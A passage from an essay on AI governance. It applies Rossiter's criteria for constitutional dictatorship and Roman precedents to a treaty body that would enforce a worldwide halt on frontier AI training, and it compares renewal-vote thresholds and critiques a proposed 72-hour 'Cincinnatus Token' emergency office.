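His criteria for beginning emergency rule require that the halt be necessary, that someone other than the enforcer begin it, and that its end be settled beforehand. National parliaments could apply all three by refusing to ratify a treaty until independent evaluators had confirmed the danger and the text included terms for ending the halt. Necessity would be the hardest to establish because much of the evidence is inside the laboratories, which may have reasons to exaggerate the danger from a rival or play down their own. Even honest evaluators would be judging a forecast. A laboratory that acted alone would fail the second criterion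 because it would have to declare the emergency itself. A treaty could later fail the third if the officials who run the halt can also amend the terms for ending it, as the council in the MIRI draft could.

The first criterion on conduct is legality, which courts in member countries could enforce, since a company that lost its chips could sue as Legion did. People in a country that had never joined might find no court with authority over the enforcer. Rossiter also wanted no right restricted more than the crisis required. For a halt, that probably means inspecting large data centers before questioning individual researchers, and trying a warning before a seizure. Judges could insist on this order, but German judges in the Weimar years would not ask whether a measure was necessary, and judges today would find a secret training program even harder to assess.

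Rossiter also wanted emergency measures to have no permanent effects. Inspectors can return confiscated chips, but it is harder to restore a research lead that a country lost while its chips were in storage, or to make a government forget which scientists it has been watching. A treaty could require governments to delete their records of those scientists, and inspectors from other member countries could check, but copies are easy to hide. Another of his rules is that emergency government should represent everyone who wants to defend the constitution. Applied to a halt, this would mean giving countries without AI companies a share in running it, which they could press for by refusing to admit inspectors. The MIRI draft does not meet this rule because it leaves the main decisions to the United States and China.

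Rossiter's last four criteria are the hardest to meet. They require that somebody answer for every action, so each seizure should be attributed to a named official whom a parliament can question. This is still possible if AI systems choose the targets, provided the official had time to refuse. The enforcer must also not decide when to stop. An outside assembly can make that decision, but it will depend on the enforcer for information about secret projects. An inspectorate could prolong its power by never quite finishing its task, as the Decemvirs did, and it would only have to describe every anomaly as a possible training run.

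Emergency power must also end with the crisis, and political life should return to its earlier condition. Neither is fully possible if AI remains a danger for as long as people know how to build it. A more modest rule could let the limits on AI stay as ordinary law but require an end to the searches, secrecy and powers of seizure that came with the emergency. Legislators could check whether those had ended without agreeing on whether AI had become safe.

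### Rome's supports when machines obey

A Roman dictator would have needed thousands of citizen soldiers to help him close the assemblies by force, and the other magistrates would still have been in office.

An enforcer with capable AI could do with a small staff what once took an army and a civil service, because machines could patrol the data centers and other programs could read the reports and freeze bank accounts. A post from the Institute for Law & AI argues that AI will expand what American presidents can do through emergency powers, law enforcement, control of information and national security operations, and will also tighten their control over how subordinates use those powers. According to the post, today's tools are enough for this. The danger therefore exists without superintelligence, and a halt that left existing AI in use would not remove it.

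The simplest replacement for the citizen army is to keep using people to enforce the halt. A treaty body could borrow its inspectors from national governments, which would go on paying them and could call them home. It could also have no troops of its own, so it would have to ask a member state to seize a data center. Both arrangements would slow the body down, and a government might protect its own laboratory. But a director who wanted to stay in power would again need many people to cooperate.

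Where people are too slow, governments could divide control of the machines. For example, nine governments could each hold a key to the system that disables chips, and the system would act only when six approve. Any four could then block it by refusing. This works only if the keys control the system, and the governments would need their own engineers to check that they do. The host country might seize the servers, and the company that wrote the software might have left a backdoor. An AI built to enforce its own expiry date has a similar weakness, because whoever can retrain it can remove the date.

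A judge who remains in office can order the enforcer to release a company's chips, but the order has little effect if the clerks, the police and the registry all run on AI systems the enforcer controls. Courts and parliaments would need their own AI systems from another supplier, and some staff who could work without them. Legislatures should also keep control of the enforcer's money and electricity, which even a very capable machine needs.

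A halt may have an advantage over other emergency measures because its rules can also bind the enforcer. If nobody, including the treaty body, may train more capable AI, the treaty body's lead over everyone else should stop growing. A laboratory that carried out a pivotal act could not accept this limit, because its plan depends on having an AI that no one else can match.

Like a Roman dictator, the director of a treaty body might hope to be admired for resigning early. Someone who had destroyed other countries' hardware would have more to fear from leaving office. A promise of immunity might make that person more willing to resign, but also more willing to commit abuses first.

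### A treaty body that must ask again every year

Suppose 100 countries set up a body to enforce a halt on 1 March 2028. Its mandate is to stop anyone in those countries from training an AI system with more than a fixed amount of computing. Its inspectors may enter any data center large enough to exceed the limit, and it may make no other rules. Its powers lapse after a year unless an assembly renews them. Each country's parliament sends one delegate to the assembly, and nobody from the body can vote. Of the 100 delegates, 60 must vote for the first renewal, 70 for the second and 80 for every later one. If a vote fails, the power to regulate AI returns to each country's legislature.

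The one-year term resembles a Cato Institute proposal for US national emergencies. The libertarian think tank wants an emergency to expire within about 20 days unless Congress approves it, and wants Congress to vote again on each one-year renewal. An international body would need longer than 20 days to hire inspectors, but after a year most of the delegates who approved the halt would still be in office to explain why they were extending it.

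Now suppose the halt begins with 90 countries in favor and loses five every year.

| Vote on 1 March | Countries in favor | Votes needed under the plan | Result under the plan | Result if 51 votes were always enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 85 | 60 | Renewed | Renewed |
| 2030 | 80 | 70 | Renewed | Renewed |
| 2031 | 75 | 80 | Lapses | Renewed |
| 2035 | 55 | – | – | Renewed |
| 2036 | 50 | – | – | Lapses |

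The rising threshold ends the body's powers five years sooner. Whether that is good depends on how dangerous AI is at that point. Ackerman designed his thresholds for the months after a terrorist attack, when the need for special powers usually fades. With an AI halt, 25 countries could end it in 2031 against the wishes of 75, even if AI was still as dangerous. A fixed threshold has the opposite fault, since a bare majority could keep inspectors in unwilling countries for as long as it liked.

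The 75 could still sign an ordinary treaty that kept the limit among themselves. They would lose their power over the other 25, where development could resume, so the halt would no longer be worldwide. Under any voting rule, either a minority can end the worldwide halt or a majority can hold the minority to it indefinitely. For a body that may search laboratories and seize property, the rising threshold seems the better risk, provided that members use the early years to negotiate a treaty that would outlast the body. Someone who thinks extinction is likely without a halt will reasonably disagree.

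The limit in the narrow mandate would need regular updating. If methods keep improving at the rate the MIRI draft estimates, a limit of 27 units in 2028 would have to fall to 1 by 2031 just to block the same systems. If the body could lower the limit itself, it would be deciding how many people it had power over. The assembly should therefore set the new limit when it votes on renewal, even though delegates will mostly have to rely on advice to answer this technical question.

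| Limit | Failure it prevents | Failure that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow mandate | The body starts to police unrelated research or speech | Dangerous training becomes possible below the limit |
| One-year term | Powers continue because nobody votes on them | Renewal becomes a habit, as in Israel |
| Renewal by outsiders | The body extends its own powers | It frightens or misleads the delegates who vote |
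| Rising majorities | A bare majority keeps the halt going for decades | A minority ends a halt that is still needed |
| No other rules | The body rewrites the treaty or its members' laws | It does lasting damage without making a rule, for example by wrecking a data center |

A halt with a fixed end date will end even if it is still needed, while one with a condition such as "until AI is safe" can continue for as long as somebody can claim the condition is unmet. The plan sets end dates for the body's powers and lets the delegates decide whether AI is safe.

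The plan has no defense against a large country that never joins. None of the five limits physically stops a director who ignores a failed vote, either. For that, the plan relies on inspectors going home when their governments recall them and on the body having no soldiers. If the director controlled an AI that could disable chips anywhere without the inspectors' help, everyone would know after a failed vote in 2031 that the body's orders had become unlawful, but nothing else might change.

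### The Cincinnatus token

In a post on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, the independent researcher Lucas Assis proposes an emergency office modelled on the Roman dictatorship. Two bodies, the "guidance system" and the "transparency tribunal", would each have to approve its use by a two-thirds majority. One person, or possibly an AI, would then be picked at random from a sealed list of 7 to 20 candidates. The chosen candidate would receive a "Cincinnatus Token", a cryptographic key that gives its holder authority to command for exactly 72 hours and then destroys itself.

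The holder could not change the charter, alter the records or extend the 72 hours. A permanent public ledger would record every command, and the holder would face an inquiry within a day of leaving office. Assis says the design makes the holder's virtue irrelevant. He credits this idea to Machiavelli, who relied on institutions but also thought it mattered that the Romans were not yet corrupt.

Several of these limits are better than Rome's. Random selection makes it hard to scheme for the office, and the holder does not decide when the emergency ends. Because the key expires automatically, nobody has to confront the holder to end the term. In principle, the design would have stopped Caesar from renewing his power.

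The key can only control machines that check for it. Soldiers who have come to admire the holder can keep obeying after the 72 hours, and so can an AI system if somebody has removed the check. Expiry also does not undo orders already carried out, so if the holder destroys every large data center in a country within the 72 hours, they stay destroyed. The token therefore suits one quick act better than a halt, which needs enforcement for years. Maintaining a halt this way would take about 120 tokens a year, each needing a new vote, and after a few months the votes would probably be as routine as El Salvador's monthly extensions.

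To prevent casual use, everyone who votes to activate the token immediately gives up their institutional roles until the outcome is known. This rule may do the most harm. It would make members think hard before voting yes, but activation needs two-thirds of both bodies, so at least two-thirds of the members would be out of office just as one person took command. One of those bodies is the tribunal that holds the inquiry. Unless its members got their seats back within a day, the only judges left would be those who had voted against the emergency or not voted. Rome made a similar mistake when it left nobody to watch the Decemvirs.

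Assis admits that nobody has set the threshold for what counts as an existential emergency, and that the federation he imagines could not start today. It would limit the power of the companies best able to build its technical systems.
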